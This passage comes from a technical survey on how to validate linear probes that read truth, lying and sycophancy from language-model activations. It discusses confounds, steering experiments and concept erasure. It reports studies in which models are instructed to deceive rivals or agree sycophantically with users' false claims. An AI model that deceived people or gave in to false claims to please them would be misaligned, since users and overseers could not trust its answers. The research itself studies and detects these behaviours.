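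In this form, every false reply follows a system prompt such as "You are a staunch conspiracy theorist", and every true reply follows "You are a helpful assistant", so a probe that only distinguished between these prompts would have an AUROC of 1.

To prevent this, the researchers placed both the true and the false reply under the same persona prompt. They call this control shared-persona prefill because they insert the replies instead of letting the model write them. The control also sets truth against compliance and likelihood, since the true reply is out of character. With the original prompts, the true reply was more likely than the false one in 83% of pairs.

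A probe might fail on this control just because the model would not have written the inserted reply. To test this, the researchers also placed both replies under the ordinary assistant prompt, where the false reply is the unnatural one. One probe's AUROC was 0.328 under the persona prompts but 0.991 under the assistant prompt, so inserted text alone can't explain its failure.

### Results on Llama 3.3 70B

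The table gives the AUROC of six probes. In the column "Original prompts", each reply follows the prompt that produced it.

| Training data of the probe | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain true and false facts | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same facts as chat replies | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
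| True facts after an instruction to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Answers to the follow-up question "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Truthful and dishonest replies to the same conversation | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| Facts plus questions the model must answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The plain-facts probe was trained on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words. Its AUROC was 0.982 when truth ran against likelihood, but 0.070 when truth ran against compliance. In the compliance set, it almost always ranked a wrong sum in the requested brackets above a correct sum in the other brackets. The wrong sum was probably also the likelier reply, but the probe's high score on the likelihood set suggests that likelihood doesn't explain this ranking.

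Surprisingly, this probe tracks compliance even though its training statements came without instructions. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models learn honesty as one of the rules they have to follow, which would make the activations for falsehoods and broken rules similar. If so, the overlap is in the model itself, and removing instructions from the probe's training data doesn't remove it.

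"Compliance" may also cover several properties. The probe trained on truthful and dishonest replies to the same conversation scored 0.032 on the bracket questions but 0.901 under the shared persona, even though the true reply goes against the prompt in both cases. Following a format and staying in character seem to affect this probe differently.

The results also vary between models, so researchers have to repeat the tests for each one. On Gemma 3 27B, a probe with the same training data scored 0.989 on the bracket questions. On Gemma 4 31B, the probe trained on plain facts was at chance on compliance (0.514) but almost perfectly inverted on persona belief (0.001), the reverse of its pattern on Llama.

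### Why an AUROC near 0 tells more than one near 0.5

An AUROC can be converted into a distance between the two groups of scores. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, use a standard result for scores that follow a bell curve within each class:

AUROC = Φ(d / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The distance d is the mean score of the true items minus the mean score of the false ones, divided by the standard deviation within the classes.

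For an AUROC of 0.070, d is about −2.1. The false replies scored 2.1 standard deviations above the true ones on average, so the probe separated the two groups as well as a probe with an AUROC of 0.930 would, but in reverse. Chance is an implausible explanation, because the compliance set has 200 true and 200 false replies, and if these are independent, a probe with no signal would have an AUROC between about 0.44 and 0.56 in 95% of cases. Some systematic difference between the two groups must have caused the inversion, and the design leaves few candidates apart from compliance.

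An AUROC near 0.5 means only that d is close to 0. The replies may be so unlike the training data that the probe responds to neither truth nor the rival property, or the probe may respond to both and the two effects cancel. The AUROC can't distinguish between these cases, which need different remedies.

Even an AUROC of 0 doesn't show that a probe is insensitive to truth. The confounded probe in the opening numerical example was sensitive to truth but had an AUROC of 0 on discordant items, because approval affected its scores more than truth did. To find out whether compliance can mask sensitivity to truth in the same way, a researcher would have to add the concordant replies "[13]" and "(11)" to the set. If the probe ranked "[13]" above "[11]", it would be sensitive to truth when the format is held constant.

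### Training on forced-opposite questions

The last probe in the table has nearly the same training data as the one trained on facts as chat replies, but with a third format that von Klinski and colleagues call forced-opposite questions. For example, the system prompt tells the model always to answer "No", and the user asks whether oxygen has the symbol O. The training set contains both answers, with "Yes" labelled as true and "No" as false. The true answer always breaks the instruction, and the model assigns the false answer more than 99% of their combined probability. A probe that tracked compliance or likelihood would get all of these items wrong.

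The new probe had an AUROC of 0.976 under the shared persona and 1.000 on all three tests. Forced-opposite questions account for most of its advantage over the probe trained on facts as chat replies, since a version without the extra topic of chemical symbols did equally well. The plain-facts probe's poor results on personas had more to do with where it took its activations. Moving from the last token of the statement to the marker that ends the model's turn raised its AUROC under the shared persona from 0.607 to 0.898.

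The perfect score on compliance is not very surprising, because the training data contained the same conflict between truth and instructions. The persona results are better evidence, because the replies were full sentences on subjects such as astrology and medicine. The score of 1.000 on persona belief is also encouraging, because no training item gave a character a false belief.

The choice of classifier may matter because forced-opposite questions make up only a third of the training data. In the other two thirds, the user asks the model to state a fact, so a true statement also complies with the request. By this count, truth and compliance still correlate at 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3, and a difference-in-means direction trained on this mixture would partly reflect compliance. The researchers used logistic regression, which can place less weight on compliance because relying on it would misclassify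 the forced-opposite items.

The probe performed worse on fictional characters. On Llama, its AUROC under the shared persona was 0.892 for a wizard from *Harry Potter*, compared with 1.000 for the conspiracy theorist. On Gemma 3, its AUROC for the wizard was 0.693. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that the training text describes fictional worlds so extensively that facts about them are entangled with facts about the real one.

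These results also give a reason not to treat the three tests as sufficient. On Gemma 4, the probe based on "Did you lie?" scored 1.000 on likelihood, 1.000 on persona belief and 0.990 on compliance, but only 0.171 under the shared persona. Some other property must have reversed its ranking. How fully the model plays the role may matter. Nora has one odd belief and is free to contradict it, whereas a committed conspiracy theorist who called the Moon landing real would be lying, and the follow-up question asks whether the model lied.

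### Perfect aliasing

The problem is worst when truth and the rival property have the same label on every training item, which Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. In the secret-bit game described earlier, this happens in the conversations with allies. Training a probe for the true bit on those conversations produces the same probe as training one for the required answer, because the labels are identical.

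With rivals, whom the model should deceive, the two labels are opposites. A probe that ranks items correctly by one label ranks them in reverse by the other, so

AUROC for the required answer = 1 − AUROC for the true bit.

The ally-trained probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the truth and therefore 0.994 for the required answer. Its low score is not evidence that the model had stopped representing the truth.

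Researchers usually validate a probe on held-out examples of the same kind as its training data. This can't resolve perfect aliasing, because the labels coincide on the held-out examples too. Jayabahu demonstrated this with Llama-3.1-8B and 15 differently worded instructions to deceive rivals. Jayabahu trained one probe on conversations with allies under one wording and kept it fixed, then trained a separate probe for each of the other 14 wordings, again on conversations with allies. For one of those 14 wordings, both probes classified every held-out conversation with an ally correctly. When tested on the same set of conversations with rivals, the fixed probe had an AUROC of 0.986 for the truth and the new probe had 0.080.

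Across the 14 wordings, the new probes scored from 0.080 to 1.000, while the fixed probe stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. A researcher who trained a new probe for each wording might have concluded that some instructions made the model hide the truth. However, a fixed probe is not always better. When Jayabahu applied probes trained on the original game to a version in which the model had to work out the bit, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282 for one model, although newly trained probes reached 1.000.

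When two properties always match in the training data, a probe may track either one. In two models that gave rivals the same answer regardless of the bit's value, probes trained on ally data still detected the truth with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969.

Training on conversations with both allies and rivals separates the labels. However, the probes that Jayabahu trained this way also had about twice as many training examples, so the extra data may explain some or all of their better scores. The method also requires labelled examples of deception, which may not be available for a model that has never been caught lying.

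When the prompt states the bit, a probe can also recover it without detecting anything like a belief, because the model may just retain a copy. In another version, the prompt gave the lengths of two queues and a rule for comparing them, so the model had to work out the bit. In Gemma-2-9B, the probe for the worked-out bit stayed at chance through layer 16 before rising to 1.000, whereas a stated bit was readable by layer 4. This delay suggests that the later signal was not a direct copy of the prompt.

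### An approval test set

Moral labels that come from annotators are perfectly confounded with what the annotators endorse. In factual statements, however, truth can vary independently of whether people approve of the act described, so a researcher can build a test for approval like the ones for compliance and likelihood. The items in which truth and approval disagree are unwelcome truths, which are true statements about something people judge bad, and flattering falsehoods, which credit someone with something good that never happened.

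| | Approved | Disapproved |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True | Thomas Jefferson founded the University of Virginia. | Thomas Jefferson held hundreds of people in slavery. |
| False | Thomas Jefferson freed everyone he had enslaved. | Thomas Jefferson sold military secrets to the British. |

Each subject should supply all four kinds of statement, so that a probe can't use the subject's name to tell them apart. Abendroth and Richter (2026), in *More than true or false*, built a similar set to study human readers, with 56 claims on 14 controversies. Each controversy had a true and a false claim for each side. On biofuels, one false claim was that German biomass could already meet the country's entire demand for fuel. That design crosses truth with stance instead of approval, but the same layout can be used for approval.

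In the same study, readers made more errors on false claims that matched their beliefs. Raters' impressions are therefore a poor source of truth labels for flattering falsehoods, so the researcher should take the labels from historical or scientific records. The model also has to know the facts, which the researcher can check by asking it about each one while it is in its ordinary assistant role.

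Three separate groups of raters should measure approval, sentiment and endorsement. The first group should see only the act, such as "freeing everyone one has enslaved", because disbelief in the full sentence could affect their approval ratings. The second should judge how positive or negative the full sentence sounds. The third should estimate how many people would accept it, since some flattering falsehoods are popular myths. The researcher can compute likelihood from the model, then should choose statements that balance sentiment, endorsement and likelihood as closely as possible across the four cells. Every statement should follow the same neutral prompt, as in the shared-persona control.

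Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) show in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* that such ratings can be reliable. Three raters who did not know the hypothesis scored 300 questionnaire items on seven-point scales after practising on 20 others. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.781 for valence and 0.726 for social desirability. It was only 0.098 for how far an item depended on specifically human circumstances, which is too low for that rating to be a useful control. Researchers should check agreement on approval in the same way.

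Some acts have no agreed moral value. Annotators for *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (2025) could mark a survey question as having no clear approval direction, and their labels were final before anyone looked at the models' outputs. Both rules would suit an approval test set. A pretest is also important because researchers' own biases can easily shape the items they select, as Pennycook, Binnendyk and colleagues (2021) warn in *A Practical Guide to Doing Behavioral Research on Fake News and Misinformation*. Here, a researcher might unintentionally choose falsehoods much less plausible than the truths.

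### What each kind of probe should score

The formula for AUROC gives the pattern to expect from each kind of probe. Let a probe's score be

αt + βs + noise,

where t is +1 for true and −1 for false, s is +1 for approved and −1 for disapproved, and the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 1. The probe's sensitivity to truth is α and its sensitivity to approval is β. The AUROC for truth is then Φ(√2(α − β)) on the discordant items and Φ(√2(α + β)) on the concordant ones. If the researcher compares only statements with the same approval, it is Φ(√2α).

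| Probe | α | β | Truth, discordant items | Truth, concordant items | Truth, same approval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Truth | 1.5 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Approval | 0 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| Equal mixture | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Mixture with more approval | 1 | 1.5 | 0.24 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Disapproval | 0 | −1.5 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

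On discordant items alone, the equal mixture looks like a probe that responds to neither property, and a probe for disapproval looks like a perfect truth probe. The concordant items distinguish the probes in each pair.

A probe could plausibly score bad news as truer, because a model trained on human writing may have learned this tendency from people. Readers consistently judge the negative wording of a statement more likely to be true than the equivalent positive wording. *Distrusting minds, skeptical judgments?* gives the example that 61% of German women are unsatisfied with their appearance, which could also be worded as 39% being satisfied.

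Pairs like this are also useful as test items because the wording changes while the fact stays the same. For this reason, an experiment in *Negatively-Biased Credulity and the Cultural Evolution of Beliefs* presented the same information as either a potential loss or a potential gain. A truth probe should give both versions the same score. If the scores differ, the probe is responding to sentiment.

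The researcher can also estimate the two sensitivities from the results. If z_D and z_C are the values at which Φ equals the discordant and concordant AUROCs, then

α = (z_C + z_D) / (2√2) and β = (z_C − z_D) / (2√2).

If the AUROC is 0.30 on the discordant items and 0.98 on the concordant ones, α is about 0.54 and β about 0.91, so the probe is sensitive to truth but more sensitive to approval. The formula fails when an AUROC is 0 or 1, because z is then infinite, but the researcher can compare the cells' mean scores directly. The calculation also assumes that truth and approval contribute independently. If the probe separates true from false much better among approved acts than among disapproved ones, that assumption is wrong and a single α would mislead.

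With 100 statements per cell, the standard error of each discordant or concordant AUROC is about 0.04 near chance, which is small enough to distinguish most of the patterns in the table. Statements about the same person are not fully independent, so the real uncertainty would be somewhat larger. Using 100 different subjects in each cell would therefore be better than using 20 subjects with five statements each.

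If a probe fails the test, the researcher can add unwelcome truths and flattering falsehoods to its training data, as von Klinski and colleagues did with forced-opposite questions. The retrained probe would then need a test on a different kind of material. For example, a probe trained on statements about the deeds of historical figures could be tested on statements about the side effects of medicines, such as "This vaccine never causes a fever", a flattering falsehood about something most people approve of.

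## Agreeing with a user who is right and with one who is wrong

To vary truth and agreement independently, an experiment needs a short conversation in which the user makes a claim that the model can accept or reject. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) built such conversations in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* to study sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its users or flatter them excessively. In one, the user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks, while in another the user gives the correct answer, 6.

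| | The model answers 6 | The model answers 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The user claims 6 | True agreement | False disagreement |
| The user claims 5 | True disagreement | False agreement |

The researchers call agreement with a true claim "genuine" and agreement with a false claim "sycophantic". The experiment also needs replies that disagree with the user, because an agreeing reply is true exactly when the user's claim is true. A probe trained only on agreeing replies could therefore be detecting the truth of either the reply or the user's claim.

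The dataset also varies praise independently of the other two properties. Some replies begin with praise such as "You are brilliant", and others with a lukewarm remark such as "That's a passable question", so that a direction for praise can't just detect the presence of a remark. The dataset introduces the user as a mathematics professor, which makes praise for a subtraction excessive whether or not the answer is right.

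Agreeing that 18 − 12 is 5 is sycophantic only if the model can compute the correct answer. Vennemeyer and colleagues therefore kept only questions that the model could answer when the user expressed no opinion. The correct answer had to be at least 2.7 times as probable as the most probable alternative (a gap of 1 in log probability), and at least 80% of 50 sampled answers had to be correct. On these questions, the model almost never agreed with a false claim by itself. The researchers therefore presumably supplied most of the replies that agree with false claims, and the activations for those examples come from a model processing a reply it did not generate.

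### Where the two kinds of agreement separate

The researchers computed a difference-in-means direction for each behaviour, comparing the replies that showed it with all the others. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for true and false agreement were almost identical in layers 2 to 10, with a cosine of about 0.99. The cosine fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and from layer 30 the two directions became somewhat more similar again. The praise direction had a cosine below 0.2 with both of them in every layer. Four other models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, showed the same overall pattern.

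Classification errors changed in the same way. In the early layers of Llama 3.3 70B, the directions separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but misclassified 42% of false agreements as true ones. In the late layers, that share fell to 7.5%.

A cosine near 0 might suggest that the model has two unrelated kinds of agreement, but it is also what two general signals would produce. Let A be the direction from disagreeing to agreeing replies. Let W combine the direction from false to true replies with the direction from false to true user claims. If all four cells are equally common and the signals add up, the direction for true agreement is proportional to A + W and the one for false agreement to A − W. If A and W are also at right angles, the cosine between the two is

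(|A|² − |W|²) / (|A|² + |W|²).

A cosine of 0.99 means that W is only about 7% as long as A, so the early layers carry almost nothing but agreement. A cosine of 0.07 means that W is about 93% as long as A. On this account, the agreement signal remains at layer 25, and the model has added a truth signal of similar strength. The geometry is good evidence that truth and agreement are separate, but it can be explained without a special mechanism for sycophancy.

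### Steering in both directions

If a model uses separate representations for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones, shifting its activations along the direction for false agreement should change how often it accepts false claims but not how often it accepts true ones. Shifting them along the direction for true agreement should change only how often it accepts true claims. Both tests are needed because the first result could also occur if acceptance of true claims were harder to change.

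Vennemeyer and colleagues measured a main effect, which is the change in the rate of the target behaviour in percentage points, and a side effect, which is the largest change in either of the other two behaviours. They defined

selectivity = main effect / max(side effect, 1 point).

The minimum of 1 point keeps a tiny side effect from producing an enormous ratio. They counted a layer as selective if the main effect was at least 3 points and the selectivity was at least 3. The table gives the effects averaged over all layers.

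| Model | Steering direction | Main effect (points) | Side effect (points) | Selective layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | False agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 | 54% |
| Qwen3-30B | True agreement | 8.67 | 0.40 | 31% |
| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 | 35% |
| Qwen3-4B | False agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 | 25% |
| Qwen3-4B | True agreement | 4.13 | 0.24 | 17% |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 | 11% |
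| Llama 3.1 8B | False agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | True agreement | 7.55 | 2.20 | 28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 | 63% |

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem that the two kinds of agreement are separate. Because of the knowledge filter, the unsteered model accepted essentially every true claim and almost no false ones, so the researchers pushed false agreement up and true agreement down. A single agreement signal could have produced the same pattern, since raising it could increase only false agreement and lowering it could reduce only true agreement.

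In a harder test, both rates can rise or fall. It uses TruthfulQA questions to which users have added their own guesses, such as that there is a secret military base under Denver Airport. The table shows how Qwen3-30B responded.

| Steering | False agreement | True agreement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.8% | 6.2% |
| Towards false agreement | 52.7% | 6.3% |
| Away from false agreement | 45.3% | 6.0% |
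| Towards true agreement | 50.7% | 9.1% |
| Away from true agreement | 49.6% | 5.3% |

Steering towards true agreement raised it by almost half, while false agreement rose by less than one point. A single agreement signal should have moved both together, so this is better evidence of separation than the larger effects on arithmetic. However, the changes are small and took a steering coefficient of 32, compared with 4 in the main experiment. The researchers applied no knowledge filter here, so some of the false agreement may have been honest error.

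The results are more mixed on SYCON-Bench, a set of longer conversations in which the user keeps pressing a false assumption. Steering towards false agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering towards true agreement. But the number of times the model changed its position rose by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

Vennemeyer and colleagues also removed the directions for one behaviour from the activations and tried to detect the others. In later layers, each behaviour became undetectable only when they removed its own directions. Steering towards one behaviour remained selective after they removed the directions for the other two. However, removing A + W from A − W leaves a direction that still contains part of A, so the steering result doesn't exclude a shared agreement signal.

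### Agreement with both sides of a question

*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) compared two kinds of agreement that started at similar rates, which avoids comparing one at its maximum with another near zero. For each topic, the user took one side in some conversations and the opposite side in others. Llama-3-8B, speaking as a friend in a casual chat, agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Buchan classed a topic as sycophantic if the model agreed with each side more than 60% of the time. This criterion doesn't need an answer key, because nobody can consistently hold both views.

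The steering direction was the mean layer 8 activation before disagreeing replies minus the mean before agreeing ones. On sycophantic topics, steering cut agreement by 89% from a baseline of 93%. It also cut agreement with established facts, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% from a baseline of 96%, so the direction was not specific to sycophancy. An evaluation that tested only false claims would have missed this second drop.

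Part of the difference comes from measuring the effect in percentages, which can hide how much more certain a model is of one answer than another when it gives both more than 90% of the time. In log-odds, agreement fell by about 4.8 on the sycophantic topics and 1.6 on the facts, so the effect on sycophantic agreement was about three times as large, rather than six times as large.

Buchan also found that the activations for the two kinds of agreement occupied different subspaces, with a similarity of 0.15 to 0.20 on a scale where 1 means identical. Random splits of the same data gave about 0.32. But the steering direction projected almost equally onto both subspaces, with a ratio of 0.90 to 0.97. Buchan concludes that the distinction was readable from the activations but not "writable" through them.

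The two-signal account gives a simple explanation. A direction computed from agreement and disagreement is roughly A, and A has the same dot product with A + W as with A − W. It can't target one kind of agreement because it was computed without separating the two kinds. Vennemeyer and colleagues did separate them, so their directions include W. The two studies are compatible on this point, although the equal projections don't explain why steering affected sycophantic agreement so much more.

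When Buchan removed the instruction to act as a friend, agreement on the sycophantic topics fell from 93% to 5% without any steering, while the model still affirmed every established fact. Agreement on those topics apparently depended on the friendly framing alone, whereas the model had independent grounds for affirming the facts. Even so, steering at half the main strength under the neutral prompt reduced agreement with the facts from 100% to 70%.

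Subject matter could also explain why the subspaces differ, since most of the sycophantic topics were matters of taste, such as tea or coffee, and the facts were mostly scientific. The arithmetic conversations avoid this problem because the same subtraction can appear in every cell.

### How the user's opinion reaches the answer

A model can agree with a user who says 6 because it would have answered 6 anyway. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026) traced what happens when the user's opinion does change the answer in *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models*. They used multiple-choice science questions that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly by itself but got wrong after the user named a wrong option.

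The researchers took the activation at the last token of the prompt without an opinion and substituted it into the run with the opinion, one layer at a time. The substitution began to restore the correct answer at around layer 12. The model did not select an answer until layer 17, so the opinion had reached the last token several layers earlier. As a control, they swapped the letters of two options in a prompt with no opinion, which changed the correct letter. In this control, substitution had almost no effect before layer 17.

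A small set of early attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, carried the user's opinion. Probes on these heads could decode the user's wrong answer well but not the correct one. Disabling a few of the heads removed most of the sycophantic agreement and barely affected accuracy on questions where the user gave no opinion. In two other models, this role was spread across more heads. When the user asked only "Are you sure?", different heads were responsible.

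Chen and colleagues tested only wrong opinions. An attention head that copies the user's wrong answer would presumably copy a right one too, which would fit the finding that true and false agreement look alike in early layers.

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the attention heads of Gemma-3-4B to detect when the model dropped a correct answer after the user expressed doubt. They compared these probes with an existing set of truthfulness directions for attention heads. The average cosine similarity between the two sets was −0.22, and the two sets shared 32% of their 32 most informative heads.

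Steering along the truthfulness direction made the first and second answers more accurate but hardly changed how often the model abandoned a correct answer. Steering against the sycophancy direction reduced that rate from 40.7% to 34.4%, and from 51.7% to 25.0% in Llama 3.2 3B.

A model that had merely become stubborn would also abandon fewer correct answers. The paper doesn't report separately how often steered models corrected their wrong answers, but we can calculate this from the published accuracies. The share of all questions on which the answer went from wrong to right rose from about 11% to 18% in Gemma and fell slightly in Llama, from about 12% to 11%, so neither model had simply stopped changing its answers.

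### Why directions for reading and steering differ

In the same study, a probe on the full activation at layer 15 of Gemma detected sycophancy with 99.6% accuracy, but steering with probes of this kind did not reduce it (41.2%, compared with 40.7% without steering). If Genadi and colleagues had tested only the full activation, they might have concluded that the model did not use the information.

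A model with two numbers per activation shows how this can happen. Let the activation be (t + n, n), where t is +1 for true and −1 for false, and n is noise that affects both numbers equally. The mean activations for true and false differ only in the first number, so the difference-in-means direction is (1, 0), but its scores include the noise. The best probe is (1, −1), which subtracts the second number from the first and recovers t exactly. Steering along (1, −1) is inefficient, though, because a push of length 1 moves the first number by only 0.71 and changes the second, which has nothing to do with truth, by the same amount.

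Sadeghi and Becker measured how much this weakens steering in three models. They adjusted the strength of each direction so that all of them changed the model's next-word predictions on unrelated sentences by the same average amount. Otherwise, a direction could appear better because it disturbed the model more. The best truthfulness probe then changed the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the difference in means did. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the difference in means (99–111%).

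This contrast matters when testing whether a model uses truth or sentiment. If both directions come from well-trained probes, the sentiment direction may steer better just because it loses less of its effect. Using the difference-in-means direction for both would make the comparison fairer, but that direction is worse for reading. Its AUROC was 0.60 to 0.89, compared with 0.96 to 0.98 for the best probes.

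A good probe can't be used to predict which cases steering will change. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports an experiment on medical questions in which the correlation between a probe's confidence about a case and the effect of steering on it was −0.002.

Strong steering also damages the text. In Buchan's experiment, doubling the main steering strength reduced the share of valid replies from at least 88% to below 68%. When Genadi and colleagues steered several layers at once, Llama sometimes produced phrases such as "Einstein, but Einstein". The direction of steering can matter as much as its strength. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering towards joy left the text mostly coherent, while steering towards anger could make it profane and incoherent.

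An intervention can seem to work when it has only damaged the model's writing, because a model that can no longer write a proper sentence also agrees with fewer false claims. Researchers therefore need to report how many replies are still valid and compare each direction with random ones of the same length. When Buchan made this comparison on some of the items, the reductions in sycophantic and factual agreement differed by only 7 points for random directions, compared with 75 for the real direction.

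### Valence can change a choice

Even when the text stays coherent, steering along a direction may change the model's answers through sentiment instead of truth or agreement. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found directions for valence and for arousal (from calm to excited) in three models. Increasing arousal raised sycophancy almost steadily on three benchmarks, and decreasing it lowered sycophancy. Valence had a less consistent effect, and random directions had almost none.

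The researchers suggest that part of the effect comes from individual words. "Sure" and "sorry" differ in valence and arousal, so steering along these directions makes one of the words more likely, which can lead the model to comply or refuse. A direction could therefore change how often a model agrees without carrying any information about the user's claim.

Valence can also affect choices without changing any words. Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, computed a valence direction from short passages describing good and bad states of mind. Without steering, a model then wrote descriptions of two meaningless places, such as "Zone K7" and "Zone M2". They had the model process the same text again, adding the valence direction only during the passages about one zone. They switched it off before asking the model which zone it wanted to continue in.

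In five of seven models, positive steering clearly made the model favour the steered zone, and negative steering made it favour the other. The visible text was identical in every condition, so the difference must have come from the stored results of the model's earlier processing. Random directions and directions for unrelated contrasts, such as indoors and outdoors, had much smaller effects. The effect reversed when the model was asked which zone to avoid, so steering had not simply made one zone's name more likely.

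In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent before the model's later training and emerged mainly during preference optimization, in which a model learns from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. The valence direction barely changed during this training, so the model apparently learned to use a signal it already had.

Neither zone was a true or false answer, so truth can't explain the choice. A supposed truth direction that includes some valence might therefore change a model's verdicts through that valence. This is another concern about steering along the shared axis for "good" and "true". The zones could also serve as a control, because if steering with a truth direction changed which meaningless zone a model preferred, the direction would probably contain valence as well.

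### Moral questions without an answer key

The agreement grid needs a correct answer to tell true agreement from false. For matters of opinion, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, instead counted a model as sycophantic if it first took a neutral position and then adopted the user's view under pressure. They compared this with giving in on facts and found similar steering directions for the two in Gemma-3-12B (cosine 0.84) but not in Llama-3.1-8B (−0.11). Probes trained on one kind and tested on the other had AUROCs of 0.87 and 0.91 in Gemma, but only 0.61 and 0.70 in Llama. Depending on the model, a direction that captures sycophancy about facts may miss sycophancy about opinions.

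In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) tested nine models on factual questions and on moral scenarios from the ETHICS benchmark, using annotators' labels as the answer key for the moral scenarios. They then added a claim that experts or most people favoured the other answer. Some of these nudges pointed towards the benchmark answer and others away from it. The researchers divided the share of wrong answers that helpful nudges corrected by the share of correct answers that misleading nudges overturned. A ratio above 1 means the model is more likely to change its answer when the change is an improvement.

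The rate at which models corrected wrong answers, divided by the rate at which they gave up correct ones, averaged 1.58 on factual questions and 1.04 on moral questions. GPT-4o corrected 20.9% of its wrong factual answers and gave up 6.4% of its correct ones, a ratio of 3.26. On moral questions, it corrected 15.3% and gave up 13.1%, a ratio of 1.17. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models respond to moral pressure without regard to whether it pushes them toward the right answer or away from it.

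However, the models' moral answers matched the benchmark only 50.3% of the time before any pressure, about what guessing would achieve on two-option questions. If a model's answers are unrelated to the labels, the split into "right" and "wrong" answers is random. Both groups should then change equally often, and the ratio should be close to 1 however well the model judges moral pressure. GPT-4o surprisingly scored only 48.6% on scenarios that annotators largely agreed on, so the conversion to two-option questions may have affected the labels.

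The difference is smaller when the comparison ignores the labels. When the published rates for each model are combined, nudges against the initial answer changed about 34% of factual answers and 37% of moral ones. Kim and Flanigan say they don't treat the ETHICS labels as moral truth. The near-chance scores also make it unclear whether the labels are a useful reference for these models at all.

A model's replies can also be compared with its own judgment in a neutral setting. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) compares how models judged people's conduct when evaluating a post independently and when replying to the person who wrote it. In their replies, the models softened or withheld negative verdicts. This comparison shows an effect of the audience without assuming which verdict is right, but the independent verdict could be wrong.

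A model can change its moral judgment in response to someone else's view without being sycophantic. In *Beyond Sycophancy*, Wang and Koch (2026) gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas to rate from 1 to 7, then presented arguments for other positions on the scale. Models shifted substantially towards nearby positions but resisted distant ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved readily towards a view two points away, but in 157 trials with views at least four points away it never adopted the position advocated. A model that always deferred to pressure would have followed the distant arguments too. On factual questions, distance had no significant effect for three of the four models tested. The ratings don't show whether the shifts towards nearby moral positions were improvements, which is itself a moral question.

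Buchan's method of presenting both sides can at least identify inconsistent agreement on moral questions. On the ethics of zoos, the model agreed with the two opposing positions 73% and 87% of the time, which is sycophancy by Buchan's criterion. Based on results for other topics, steering was expected to reduce this agreement by 72%, but it reduced it by only 24%, closer to the reduction for established facts. Buchan suggests that the model may have had a trained moral stance that only looked like sycophancy. If so, the same replies would count as sycophantic by the behavioural test but as something more stable by the steering test, and there is no answer key to decide between them.

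## Erasing sentiment before training the probe

Crossing truth with sentiment keeps a probe from using one to predict the other, but the activations still contain sentiment, which can shift a truth probe's scores. A researcher can also remove sentiment from the activations and train the truth probe on what remains. Researchers developed this method, called concept erasure, mainly to keep classifiers from using properties such as gender. *The Medium Is Not the Message* (2025) applies the method to a different confounder, the source or language of a document.

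### The procedure

The experiment has six steps:

1. Label a set of texts as positive or negative in sentiment.
2. Run the texts through the model and record activations at the layer and token where the truth probe will read.
3. Use the labels to fit an eraser, a function that removes the average difference between positive and negative texts from any activation.
4. Apply the eraser to the activations of statements labelled true or false. This step needs no sentiment labels.
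5. Train a new truth probe on the altered activations and test it on other statements.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with an eraser that removes an irrelevant direction of the same size.

The last step is to erase an irrelevant direction as a control, since removing any direction might damage the probe. One way to get such a direction is to shuffle the labels before fitting the eraser. In *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026), a linear probe explained 90.3% of the variance in a property of astronomical objects before erasure and none of it afterwards. With an eraser fitted to shuffled labels, the probe still explained 90.2%.

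A random direction is a weak control because one direction out of several thousand usually carries very little of the variation in the activations. In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) therefore matched the energy of the random erasures to that of the real ones. A stricter control would erase a real property unrelated to truth, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense.

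It also helps to test the original truth probe on the altered activations without retraining it. The change in its accuracy shows how much it relied on sentiment, while the retrained probe's accuracy shows whether truth is still readable after sentiment is erased.

### Iterative nullspace projection

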